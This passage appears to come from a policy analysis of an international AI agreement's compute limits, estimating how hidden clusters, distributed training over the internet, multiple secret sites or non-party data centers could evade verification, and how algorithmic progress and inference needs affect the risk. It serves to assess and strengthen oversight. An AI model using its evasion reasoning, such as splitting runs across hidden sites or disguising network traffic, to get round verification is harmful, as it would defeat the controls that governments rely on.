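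The owners could try to pool their hardware over the internet. Extrapolating DiLoCo's losses to 1,200 participants suggests that they would need about four times as much computation. That would still leave them with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4 used, so the technical penalty alone would not make the divided hardware harmless. The practical difficulties seem larger. Hundreds of people hiding from inspectors would have to find and trust one another, and one informer could expose them all. Their chips would also differ in age and type. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual traffic such a network creates, though a competent group might disguise it.

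One owner with several hidden sites would avoid most of those difficulties. With ten sites of 1,000 H100e each, the same extrapolation gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about as much as GPT-4's training. A state could afford more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run split among 20 data centers and argues that a 30 percent increase in cost would be well within the budget of a country determined to cheat. The 30 percent is only an example. DiLoCo's losses suggest an increase nearer 80 percent, but a government could probably pay that too.

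A country outside the agreement would not need to split its chips among small hidden sites. Huawei's Horinger campus, with about 81,000 H100e, could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if its chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. That is about 80 times what a hidden 1,000-chip cluster could do, and it would take one site rather than the more than 1,000 in the scattered example. For frontier training, one large data center in a country that refuses inspections is a bigger problem than most of the remaining hidden computing.

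Hidden clusters would become more capable as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need a 200-fold improvement to train a model matching Grok 4 in 90 days. That would take 4.8 years at 3-fold a year, by which time many of the chips might have failed, but only about 15 months at 60-fold. The draft's restrictions on research therefore matter as much as another round of searching would for limiting the danger from the computing that remains outside.

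These comparisons are all about training. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around 1 terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape the draft's rules could already run such a model. Scher and colleagues accept this because they do not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained and released a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to lower the cluster limit drastically, and the 1.2 million H100e in our central estimate could run about 75,000 copies.
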